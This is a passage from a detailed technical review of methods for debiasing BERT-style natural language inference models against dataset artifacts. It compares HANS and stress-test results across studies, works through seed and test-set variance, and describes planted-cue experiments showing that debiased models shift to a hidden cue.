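BERT's entailment scores also rose, from 67.2 to 84.7 on lexical overlap and by less on the other two rules, so its gains did not come from labeling every pair as non-entailed. Because half of the pairs for each rule are entailed, accuracy can be calculated from the two F1 scores. Averaged over the three rules, BERT's accuracy rose from about 52% to about 67%.

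The disagreement among the three studies' results must come from how they trained and tested their models. All three debiased against the same artifact and used the same training data, so the correlations between cues were the same.

The studies had different baselines on HANS, where untreated BERT scored about 52% for He and colleagues, 61.9% for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and 63.8% for Liu and colleagues. On non-entailed pairs alone, it scored about 4% for He and colleagues and 25% for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Low baselines are not unusual. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports 53.5% on HANS for untreated BERT, using the test suite of Liu and colleagues, which is about ten points below their figure. An accuracy of 67% is a gain of fifteen points over the baseline of He and colleagues, but would be a gain of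 three to five points over the two higher baselines.

Training length also differs. He and colleagues found that residual fitting converged slowly, so they trained the debiased BERT for eight epochs, or passes through the data, and the untreated one for four. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained all their BERT models for three epochs. Because He and colleagues did not train an untreated model for eight epochs, their comparison cannot separate the effect of debiasing from that of longer training.

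There is also some evidence that much of the gain had little to do with the particular cue. The three bias-only models received very different inputs, yet BERT's average accuracy on HANS was about 67% with the hypothesis-only model, 65% with the bag of words and 69% with the handcrafted one. He et al. say the hypothesis-only model helps less because it captures no overlap. That explanation fits the results for the subsequence and constituent rules, but on lexical overlap, debiasing with the hypothesis-only model gave the best result of the three.

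The antonym stress test shows the same pattern. It creates contradictions by replacing a word with its antonym, so the two sentences share nearly all their words, and a model that relies on overlap would wrongly predict entailment. BERT's F1 for contradiction rose from 66.0 to 75.4, 75.3 and 76.0 when it was debiased with each of the three bias-only models. A common cause, like the longer training or a general shift towards harder examples, would explain such similar gains more easily than three separate effects on three sets of cues.

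Longer training probably doesn't fully explain the gains on HANS, however. He and colleagues also tried deleting every training pair that the hypothesis-only classifier got right. This crude method reduced BERT's accuracy on MNLI to 65.5%, but its accuracy on HANS was about 63%, roughly eleven points above their baseline. They mention doubled training time only for residual fitting. Removing pairs whose hypotheses give away the label may therefore have weakened the overlap cue too, as it would if crowd workers often produced both cues in the same pair.

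The two weaker models also trained for longer when debiased, 80 epochs instead of 30, and gained much less. This is unsurprising for Decomposable Attention, which cannot distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor", so reweighting the training examples could not teach it to reject that pair. ESIM does not have this limitation. He and colleagues suspect that BERT benefits from its pretraining on large amounts of text. If so, removing one shortcut helps with another only when the model has already learned more reliable features.

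Two studies that use the same debiasing formula may also get different side effects if they apply it at different strengths. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* describes the product of experts as "very sensitive" to two settings, the weight of the bias-only model's prediction and the weight of that model's own loss. The paper tried 42 combinations of these weights and used different ones for different tests. On MNLI, the best weight for the bias-only prediction was 0.8 for one hard set and 2.0 for another hard set and for HANS.

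### Treating overlap and testing on hypothesis-only cues

Results are much more consistent when models are both debiased for overlap and tested on it. Debiasing for overlap raised accuracy on HANS by 4.4 and 7.4 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' study, and by 5.4 and 7.2 points in Liu and colleagues' study.

Even so, the treated models made many of the original errors. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' scores for each label, averaged over the three rules, untreated BERT was right on 98% of the entailed pairs and 25% of the non-entailed pairs. These figures were 96% and 37% with the product of experts, and 90% and 49% with debiased focal loss. Debiased focal loss gained more overall, but it wrongly rejected more entailed pairs and still accepted about half of the non-entailed ones.

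The two studies' results differ on hypothesis-only cues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found almost no change on the hard set, with gains of 0.4 and 0.1 points. They attribute the slight improvement to their "powerful" bias-only model for overlap. That model's similarity features come from BERT's own representations and may well carry information about more than overlap.

Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on the surface patterns fell from 73.9% to 70.6% with reweighting and to 70.1% with the product of experts. Accuracy on the SNLI hard set also fell, by 1.3 and 0.8 points respectively. One would expect these losses if a model that loses the overlap cue relies more on the hypothesis. Reweighting still raised accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, from 83.5% to 84.2%.

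The size of the effect is uncertain. The surface-pattern set has only about 370 pairs, so a fall of 3.3 to 3.8 points is 12 to 14 more errors. The SNLI hard set is larger, but the losses there are smaller and could partly come from the change of dataset. The same two models also lost 1.2 and 1.4 points on average across four NLI datasets that do not target a particular artifact.

The treated models may also have learned less from the pairs that can be solved using overlap. Utama and colleagues found evidence of this in their product-of-experts model treated for overlap, which lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Most of the loss came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. When they added that model's predictions back at test time, MNLI accuracy recovered, but the poor performance on HANS returned. The surface patterns may include many such examples, but Liu and colleagues did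 not break down the errors.

Debiasing against overlap did improve results on the word relations, by 1.4 and 2.2 points. The two sentences in these pairs usually differ by only a few words, as in the antonym stress test, so a model that relies on overlap tends to label contradictions as entailments. This gain is better understood as another result on the artifact that was debiased than as a benefit to an unrelated skill.

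On the overlap stress test, the handcrafted treatment of He and colleagues lowered BERT's F1 for entailment from 19.2 to 15.0, although overlap was among the cues it targeted. The hypothesis-only treatment raised the same score to 27.5. He and colleagues write that all their debiased models improved on entailment in the stress tests, but the drop under the handcrafted treatment is an exception.

The overlap stress test adds words that are missing from the premise, so a model that no longer relies on overlap should be less likely to reject the entailed pairs. The fall could mean that the treatment did not weaken this reliance, or that the added phrase causes BERT to make errors for some other reason.

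### Treating length

The largest loss on any unmatched test occurred when Liu and colleagues debiased for length. Accuracy on HANS fell from 63.8% to 56.9% with reweighting and to 59.5% with the product of experts. Scores on the matched test rose by only 0.4 and 0.5 points, respectively.

The treated models may have shifted from relying on length to relying on overlap. Their HANS scores fell toward 50%, the score of a model that always follows the overlap rule, and their scores on the hypothesis-only tests hardly fell or even rose. But Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy on HANS, which would also have fallen if the models had wrongly rejected more of the entailed pairs.

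These two models also lost 3.2 and 2.6 points on ordinary MNLI pairs, by far the largest losses in the study. This is odd, because debiasing for length should have changed training only slightly. The bias-only model for length is right only 41.3% of the time. If its probabilities reflect that, it gives the correct label a probability somewhat below 0.4 on average. Most training examples then get a weight not far from 0.6, and training with nearly equal weights is close to ordinary training. Something else may have gone wrong in these runs, and Liu and colleagues offer no explanation. Without a replication, the HANS result is weak evidence that debiasing for length makes a model rely more on overlap.

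### The grid with results

The entries below are changes in percentage points from each study's own untreated BERT. Where a cell has two numbers for one test, the left is for the product of experts and the right is for debiased focal loss (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) or reweighting (Liu and colleagues). Bold marks matched tests.

| Artifact treated | Study | Hypothesis-only tests | HANS | Length stress test |
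|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | **MNLI hard set +1.7, +1.4** | −1.5, −1.2 | not tested |
| Hypothesis-only | Liu and colleagues | **SNLI hard set −0.4, +0.4; surface patterns −0.9, +0.8** | 0.0, +1.9 | −1.1, −0.6 |
| Hypothesis-only | He and colleagues | **negation stress test +1.2 (mean F1)** | about +15 | −0.4 (mean F1) |
| Overlap | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | MNLI hard set +0.4, +0.1 | **+4.4, +7.4** | not tested |
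| Overlap | Liu and colleagues | SNLI hard set −0.8, −1.3; surface patterns −3.8, −3.3 | **+7.2, +5.4** | −0.5, +0.1 |
| Length | Liu and colleagues | SNLI hard set +0.1, +0.4; surface patterns −0.6, +1.3 | −4.3, −6.9 | **+0.5, +0.4** |

The table has no row for He and colleagues' handcrafted treatment because it covers several artifacts at once. Their mean F1 on the negation test averages a rise from 2.4 to 7.3 on entailment with drops of less than a point each on contradiction and neutral.

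When a model is debiased for one artifact and tested on another, the size of the change seems to depend at least as much on the study as on the pair of artifacts. Karimi Mahabadi et al. and Liu et al. also trained against several artifacts together, so they didn't have to rely on a treatment for one artifact to help with another.

### Transfer to other NLI datasets

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested debiased models on new data that, unlike a challenge set built to isolate one cue, was not designed to mislead a model. They trained BERT on SNLI with debiasing against hypothesis-only cues, then ran it on 12 other test sets without further training. On SNLI's own hard set, debiasing raised accuracy from 80.5% to 82.2% with the product of experts and to 83.0% with debiased focal loss.

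Some of the 12 test sets contain sentences written for NLI, while others are automatic conversions of datasets for different tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. One consists of Quora question pairs, with duplicates counted as entailment. For datasets with only two labels, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues merged the model's three labels into two.

Ten of the 12 scores rose with both methods. With debiased focal loss, the ten gains ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 points. With the product of experts, scores rose by 3.8 points on SciTail, a dataset of school science questions, and by 2.6 on a dataset about the roles that participants play in an event, but by at most 0.8 on the other eight. The other two scores, on the two halves of MNLI, stayed the same or fell by up to 0.8 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no improvement there, because MNLI has much the same artifacts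 as SNLI and the cues from SNLI still work.

This result counts against the idea that debiasing a model for one artifact generally damages it. If debiasing had only replaced one shortcut with a worse one, or had made BERT learn less about the task, accuracy should have dropped on more of these datasets.

The comparison gives the debiased models an advantage, however. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tuned the strength of debiasing separately for each target dataset, trying seven values and keeping the one that scored best on that target's development set. They argue that this is necessary because the datasets share SNLI's artifacts to different degrees. But the model without debiasing had no corresponding setting, so only the debiased models could be adapted to each target. The gains were around a point, and this tuning could account for a good part of them. It also requires labelled examples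 from the target dataset.

The same test with the older InferSent encoder gave a similar but less consistent result. Debiased focal loss beat the baseline on ten of the 12 datasets, with an average relative gain of 2.6%, and the product of experts did so on nine, with an average of 3.4%. Much of both gains comes from the event-role dataset, where the score rose from 41.3% to 48.0% with debiased focal loss and to 50.5% with the product of experts. Without that dataset, the average gains are about 1.3% and 1.7%.

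A gain on a new dataset also does not show that the model relies less on an untreated artifact, since relying on that artifact may improve accuracy on the new dataset too. In the Quora pairs, for example, Utama and colleagues found that almost 80% of the training examples could be solved using overlap features alone. BERT's accuracy on the Quora pairs rose from 67.8% to 69.3% with debiased focal loss and to 68.6% with the product of experts, but a model that had come to rely more on overlap could have made the same gain.

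## Which differences survive repeat runs and finer tests

When researchers debias a model against one artifact and test it on another, the score usually changes by only one to four points. Chance alone can produce a change of that size. Training involves random choices, so repeating it gives a somewhat different model. The test set is also only a sample, so a different few hundred sentence pairs would give a different score.

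### One recipe, a hundred models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured the first effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

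On MNLI's development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. They also agreed on the entailed half of HANS, where every model scored at least 93% on each of the three rules. The non-entailed half was very different (accuracy in percent):

| Rule | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
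| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

On pairs that swapped the subject and object, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. On passives, no model scored above 4%.

The non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points on those pairs amounts to about 2 points in the overall score.

McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). Models that do relatively well on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs and those that fail on them lie in separate regions of low training loss, called basins, with higher loss between them. The runs therefore seem to learn different solutions, and a debiased model with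 a better HANS score may have found one that ordinary training also sometimes finds.

### Why 30,000 pairs are not enough

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT on SNLI and MNLI together with ten seeds. The standard deviation across runs was 0.24 points on MNLI, 0.40 on the SNLI hard set and 1.51 on HANS, even though HANS is about nine times as large as the hard set.

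To explain this, they split the variance of the accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if a model labels pair i correctly and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of pairs. Then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first part is the variance we would see if each pair flipped between right and wrong independently, and it shrinks as the test set grows. The second part comes from pairs that flip together, and adding pairs of the same kind does not reduce it. On HANS, the first part alone would give a standard deviation of only 0.10 points. Nearly all the variation comes from the second part, because pairs from the same template resemble each other and a model tends to get many of them right or wrong at once. On the SNLI hard set, where people wrote the sentences, the two parts are about equal.

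On small test sets, most of the variation between runs can come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 runs of the standard-sized BERT on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of similar examples. So most of the models that looked better than others did so by luck with the particular test examples. For the larger BERT, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation would remain even with unlimited examples.

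An apparent improvement can also come from choosing when to stop training. Zhou and colleagues normally picked the saved version of BERT that did best on MNLI, which gave a mean of 61.6% on HANS. When they used most of HANS to pick the version and tested it on the rest, the mean was 64.3%. A debiasing study that tunes its settings on HANS gets some of this benefit too.

### The cross-tests against the noise

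In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' four untreated runs, HANS scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.95. The paper gives no standard deviation for the models treated for hypothesis-only cues. If their HANS scores are also averages of four equally variable runs, the difference between treated and untreated models has a standard error of about 1.3. The treated models scored 1.5 and 1.2 points lower, which is about what one would expect if the treatment had no effect on HANS. These results are evidence against a large gain, but they do not establish a loss.

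Liu and colleagues report medians of three runs. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference between two such medians varies almost as much as the score from a single run. The noise in that difference on HANS is therefore about 1.4 points, if their models vary as much between runs as those of Zhou and colleagues.

For the surface patterns, the main problem is the size of the test. With about 370 pairs and an accuracy of 73.9%, the standard error of one score is

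√(0.739 × 0.261 / 370) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

More training runs would not reduce this error, because each run is tested on the same 370 pairs. Comparing two models on the same pairs is somewhat more precise, since only the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. Liu and colleagues do not report how many such pairs there were. If they made up 15% of each test set, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.0 points on the surface patterns and 0.7 on the SNLI hard set.

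The table compares the changes on unmatched tests with these rough estimates, all in percentage points. Each cell lists the product of experts first.

| Treated → tested | Study | Change | Approximate noise | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only → HANS | Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | −1.5, −1.2 | 1.3 (runs) | no large gain, loss not established |
| Hypothesis-only → HANS | Liu and colleagues | 0.0, +1.9 | 1.4 (runs) | no clear change |
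| Overlap → SNLI hard set | Liu and colleagues | −0.8, −1.3 | 0.4 (runs), 0.7 (test pairs) | small loss plausible |
| Overlap → surface patterns | Liu and colleagues | −3.8, −3.3 | 2.0 (test pairs) | loss possible |
| Length → HANS | Liu and colleagues | −4.3, −6.9 | 1.4 (runs) | loss credible, cause unclear |

Only the loss on HANS after debiasing against length is clearly larger than the noise. The same models' drop of about three points on ordinary MNLI pairs is also too large to be explained by the random seed, since the 100 runs by McCoy and colleagues span only 1.2 points on MNLI. So the debiasing, or something else about those runs, changed the models.

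The losses after treatment for overlap are less certain. All four are in the same direction, but they are measured against the same untreated baseline, and an unusually good baseline would make every treated model look worse. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found no loss on their own hard set. A small loss is plausible in Liu and colleagues' setup, but there isn't enough evidence to expect one elsewhere.

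Random seed variation probably does not explain the large gain on HANS that He and colleagues found after treating BERT for hypothesis-only cues. Their treated model scored about 67%. A hypothetical model that matched the best score from any of the 100 runs on each part of HANS would reach about 65% overall. However, the 100 runs averaged 57%, and measured from that average, the gain would be ten points instead of fifteen.

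Baselines also differ between studies by more than random seeds can explain. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) followed the training setup of the 100 runs, and their models averaged 52% on HANS over ten seeds. They mention that hardware and software changes may affect the resulting models. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline trained with the same code but without debiasing.

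### Training for longer

He and colleagues also trained their treated BERT for eight epochs and the untreated one for only four. Min and colleagues report that training for more than ten epochs "significantly improves HANS performance in all settings". Their settings were ordinary text, a graph of the text's meaning, and two ways of combining them. None involved debiasing, so if the remark is right, longer training alone can improve HANS performance. But the remark appears in an appendix that gives no numbers for it, so it doesn't help estimate the effect of the four extra epochs.

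Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) found in *Looking at the Overlooked* that longer training had little effect on HANS accuracy. They trained models on MNLI for 20 epochs instead of three, using three seeds. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 63.9% to 65.8%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.3 points, and RoBERTa's changed from 73.3% to 73.0%. Their BERT started about twelve points higher than that of Min and colleagues, so longer training may help mainly when a model still answers "entailment" almost every time after the first few epochs. The untreated BERT of He and colleagues did this, so longer training may explain part of their gain.

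### Answering "entailment" less often

A model can improve on HANS without getting better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Suppose it gives entailed pairs an entailment probability of 0.99 and non-entailed pairs 0.90. It labels everything as entailment and scores 50%. If training then lowers the entailment logit by 3 on every pair, the probabilities in a two-label model fall to 0.83 and 0.31, and accuracy rises to 100%. The model still ranks the pairs as before and has only become less likely to answer "entailment". On other data, the same shift could make it reject correct entailments.

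For this reason, a study needs to report accuracy on both halves of HANS. Rajaee and colleagues do so for longer training and for two debiasing methods that use weak models to find the examples to treat. In one, BERT trains further on "forgettable" examples, those that a simple word-averaging model never learned or learned once and then forgot. The other is the product of experts with TinyBERT, a much smaller relative of BERT, in place of the bias-only model. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, and the last column follows from the two before it:

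| Method | MNLI | HANS | Entailed half | Non-entailed half | Share of "entailment" answers on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 | 63.9 | 98.5 | 29.3 | 85 |
| Longer training | 83.4 | 65.8 | 99.0 | 32.6 | 83 |
| Forgettable examples | 82.7 | 73.8 | 91.8 | 55.9 | 68 |
| Product of experts | 80.0 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 62.2 | 55 |

The product of experts gained 33 points on one half and lost 27 on the other, for an overall gain of three. The model's wrong "entailment" answers fell by 47% and its correct ones by 27%. Training on the forgettable examples was more selective: wrong "entailment" answers fell by 38% and correct ones by 7%. The product of experts did raise BERT's accuracy from 56.9% to 71.6% on WANLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers filtered.

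A model's overall score can also be stable across runs while its accuracy on each label varies. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT with debiased focal loss against overlap bias, and its overall HANS score had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. But on each of the three rules, its accuracy varied by four to five points on the entailed pairs and by three to nine on the others. Some runs predicted "entailment" more often than others, so gains on one set of pairs nearly cancelled out losses on the other.

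The same thing can happen without any training. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a graph of each sentence's meaning along with the text. Its accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. With the graphs, it answered "no" much more often on both datasets. They conclude that the graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, which helps on HANS because many of its pairs differ in small ways.

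### Pairs with little overlap

HANS covers only full overlap. To see how models behave with less, Rajaee and colleagues took BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI and tested them on all of SNLI, including its training set. They sorted the pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise and counted neutral and contradiction as one label, non-entailment. These are the accuracies in percent:

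| Share of hypothesis words in the premise | BERT, entailed | BERT, non-entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, non-entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
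| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

The overlap artifact appears almost only when every word in the hypothesis is also in the premise. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs is 13.3% in that case, but 83.0% when one or two hypothesis words are missing from the premise. HANS therefore tests an extreme case, and a gain there may have little effect on ordinary sentences with high overlap.

As overlap falls, the errors reverse. BERT misses nearly half of the entailed pairs with very few shared words but gets almost all of the non-entailed ones right. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias, a tendency to treat low overlap as a sign of non-entailment. The reverse bias affects a much wider range of overlap than the original artifact does.

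Some of this gap may arise because some pairs are harder than others. To classify "A couple sits in the grass" as entailing "People are outside", a model has to relate "couple" to "people" and "grass" to "outside", while a non-entailed hypothesis with no shared words is often about something else. SNLI also contains labelling errors, which Rajaee and colleagues say are most common in the rarer kinds of pairs, such as non-entailed pairs with full overlap. So the accuracies alone don't measure how much of the gap comes from the shortcut.

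The three methods do little to close the gap. All of them help on non-entailed pairs with full overlap, as they do on HANS, and the product of experts helps most. But on pairs with little or no overlap, the debiased models perform much like the original ones, and are sometimes less accurate on entailed pairs. That drop would be expected if debiasing makes a model less likely to answer "entailment" everywhere, since the model already gives that answer too rarely when overlap is low.

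None of these methods uses a bias-only model built for overlap. Clark and colleagues' bias-only model includes the percentage of shared words among its features, so it could in principle identify easy examples at both ends of the overlap range, but Rajaee and colleagues did not test it.

Removing all 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap, which contradict the overlap rule, from the forgettable examples lowered BERT's HANS score from 73.8% to 71.7%, still well above the untreated model's 63.9%. Most of the gain must therefore have come from other examples. A general change in how readily BERT answers "entailment" would fit this result, but BERT might also have learned something about sentence structure from pairs with less overlap.

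### Tests that do not move together

If challenge sets measured separate artifacts cleanly, scores on two tests of the same artifact should rise and fall together. Liu and colleagues tested this with ten untreated models, from the older InferSent to a large RoBERTa, running each three times. Across the 30 runs, they computed Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation.

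HANS correlated most strongly with the tests of misleading words and swapped sentences, and less with the stress tests, including the one for overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the stress tests add unnatural phrases. HANS also correlated relatively weakly with the test of word relations, even though pairs in both tests share most of their words.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because stronger models do better on almost everything, so even tests of unrelated skills correlate highly. Across the ten models' median scores, the correlations with HANS are both high, at about 0.92 for the misleading words and 0.84 for the word relations. The pattern is different among the four models older than BERT, which all score between 50% and 55% on HANS but between 39% and 63% on the word relations.

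Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by following the same model through training. For each run, they computed rank correlations between the model's scores on different tests at successive points in training, then averaged the correlations over the seeds. The correlation between the ordinary SNLI and MNLI test sets was above 0.95, but most pairs involving a challenge set had low correlations. The overlap stress test was among the least correlated with the ordinary sets.

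Debiasing can also affect the tests differently. When Liu and colleagues reweighted the training data to counter the length artifact, accuracy fell by 6.9 points on HANS and rose by 0.1 on the word-relation test. If the treated BERT had only come to rely more on overlap, its accuracy should have fallen on both.

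## Controlled experiments with planted cues and probes of internal representations

Nobody has a complete list of the artifacts in MNLI, so a benchmark study cannot rule out that a debiased model now relies on a cue the study didn't test. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a dataset with exactly two cues, debiasing a model against one of them and measuring how closely its answers follow each cue. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) did this with six small tasks. Other researchers have examined whether the internal representations of debiased models still contain the artifact.

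### Six tasks with two planted cues

In all six tasks, BERT compares two inputs and gives one of two answers. In three of the tasks, the inputs are sequences of ten numbers, which limits the influence of what BERT learned about language in pretraining. The other three use pairs of English sentences labeled entailment or non-entailment.

| Task | What the model must work out | Targeted cue | Hidden cue |
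|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | whether the first number of sequence 1 exceeds the first of sequence 2 | a "1" (yes) or a "2" (no) somewhere in one sequence | the last numbers match (yes) or the second-to-last numbers match (no) |
| Sum | whether the first five numbers add up to more in sequence 1 | same | same |
| Factorisation | whether the first five numbers of either sequence have a sum divisible by 7, 11 or 13 | same | same |
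| Lexical inference | whether two nouns are synonyms or antonyms | "like" (entailment) or "love" (non-entailment) instead of "hate" | added openings "What we believe" or "What we think" match or differ |
| Logical inference | whether a list of people makes a statement with "and" and "or" true | "running" or "cycling" instead of "walking" | added endings "once more" or "once again" match or differ |
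| Commonsense inference | which person a pronoun refers to | "Inside" or "Within" instead of "In" | "being told" or "being narrated" matches or differs |

The debiasing methods act only on the targeted cue, a single word or number. The hidden cue stands for an artifact nobody has noticed. The hidden cue is a simple overlap cue, because it depends on whether something in one input also appears in the other.

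A commonsense pair with both cues looks like this:

- **Premise:** Inside the story being told: The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders.
- **Hypothesis:** Inside the story being told: The sniper shot the terrorist because the sniper had orders.

Both "Inside" and the matching words "being told" point to entailment. Changing "Inside" to "Within" makes the targeted cue point to non-entailment but doesn't change the hidden cue or the correct answer.

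Ravichander and colleagues measure reliance on a cue as the share of the model's answers that agree with the label the cue points to. They average this share over the values of the other cue, w₂, and of the feature that determines the correct answer, t:

reliance on w₁ = Σₜ Σ_w₂ p(answer agrees with w₁ | w₁, w₂, t) · p(w₂) · p(t)

The two cues are independent of each other and of the correct answer. A model therefore scores 0.5 on a cue if it ignores the cue or solves the task perfectly. A score of 1 means the model always follows the cue, and a score below 0.5 means it tends to answer against the cue.

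The experiment compared ordinary training with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, using five random seeds. The bias-only probabilities reflect only the targeted cue and are 0.5 wherever that cue is absent, so this experiment, unlike the benchmark studies, does not depend on how well someone chose the features of a bias-only model.

### From the targeted cue to the hidden one

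Without debiasing, BERT relied heavily on the targeted cue, with scores between 0.85 and 0.99. Reweighting and the product of experts brought all of these down to between 0.47 and 0.50. A matched test would therefore have shown a complete success. Reliance on the hidden cue, however, rose:

| Task | Hidden cue, untreated | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
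| Greater number | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Factorisation | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Lexical inference | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Logical inference | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on test items without either cue, in percent, hardly improved:

| Task | Untreated | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
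|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Sum | 83.0 | 80.1 | 80.8 | 76.8 |
| Factorisation | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 67.6 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 66.6 |
| Logical inference | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 | 99.1 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.2 | 51.1 | 50.6 | 49.8 |

In lexical inference, both reweighting and the product of experts reduced reliance on the targeted cue from 0.90 to about 0.49, but reliance on the hidden cue rose from 0.75 to 1.00. Accuracy went from 67.6% to 67.1% with reweighting and 70.1% with the product of experts. The test has only 476 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and even the gain of 2.5 points may be due to chance. In commonsense inference, the debiased models followed the hidden cue every time it was present and did no better than guessing when it was absent.

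Reweighting and the product of experts increased reliance on the hidden cue on all six tasks. Confidence regularisation increased it on three and decreased it on the other three, though by only 0.01 in logical inference. Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing "consistently increases" this reliance is therefore true only of the first two methods. They also write that, on the two hardest tasks, confidence regularisation leads the model to learn neither the hidden cue nor the task. This fits commonsense inference better than factorisation, where reliance on the hidden cue rose from 0.69 to 0.76.

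Confidence regularisation also corrected reliance on the targeted cue less precisely. Reliance remained at 0.68 in commonsense inference but fell to 0.42 in lexical inference, where the model had begun to answer against the cue. The method's side effects may be smaller partly because it is a weaker treatment.

The shift occurs because the hidden cue no longer competes with the other cue. The hidden cue still predicts the label exactly as well as before. As the earlier arithmetic with two cues showed, reweighting does not change how predictive a second cue is if the cues are independent given the label, as they are here.

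When the targeted and hidden cues point to different answers, a model can agree with only one of them, so strong reliance on the targeted cue lowers the score for the hidden one. Suppose half of the test pairs with the hidden cue also contain the targeted cue, and a model follows the targeted cue whenever it is present and the hidden cue otherwise. It would score 1.00 on the targeted cue and 0.75 on the hidden one. If debiasing taught it only to ignore the targeted cue, its score on the hidden cue would rise to 1.00.

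These numbers are close to the actual results for lexical inference. The untreated model may therefore have already learned the hidden cue fully, and debiasing may only have exposed it. Separate scores for pairs with and without the targeted cue would show whether this is the case, but Ravichander and colleagues report only averages. Either way, the debiased model gives more answers that follow the hidden cue, and its users face the resulting errors.

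### Difficulty, label noise and a larger model

Substitution was strongest on factorisation and commonsense inference, the tasks BERT could not solve, and weakest on the greater number task, which it solved well. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposing that a model's use of a feature depends on how easily a classifier can extract that feature after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data gives for or against it.

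Lovering and colleagues first tested this on a small network that classified number sequences. The misleading feature was whether the sequence contained a 2, and the feature that determined the label varied in difficulty. Each of the 200,000 starting examples had both features or neither. They then replaced some examples with counterexamples, which had only the misleading feature.

When the true feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, which was equally easy, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to ignore the 2. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the network kept making errors even with a large share of counterexamples. A second experiment also supported the hypothesis. It used 20 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and several pretrained models, including BERT.

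On this account, a model that loses an easy cue will use the next easiest feature that the training data supports. Matching openings are much easier to detect than the referent of a pronoun. Ravichander and colleagues' main experiment probably had no counterexamples in its training data either. They later set both cues to be right 90% of the time to distinguish reweighting from deleting the cued examples, which suggests that the cues had always been right before.

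Substitution can occur even when a model is able to solve the task. The reweighted model for logical inference was right on 99.7% of the items without cues, but its reliance on the hidden cue was 0.90. It had learned a correct method and used it when there was no easier cue to use.

Ravichander and colleagues measure difficulty using minimum description length. A classifier trains on a small part of the labelled examples and predicts the next part, then trains on both parts and predicts the next, and so on. Each correct label adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the classifier gave it. A lower total means the task is easier to learn from few examples.

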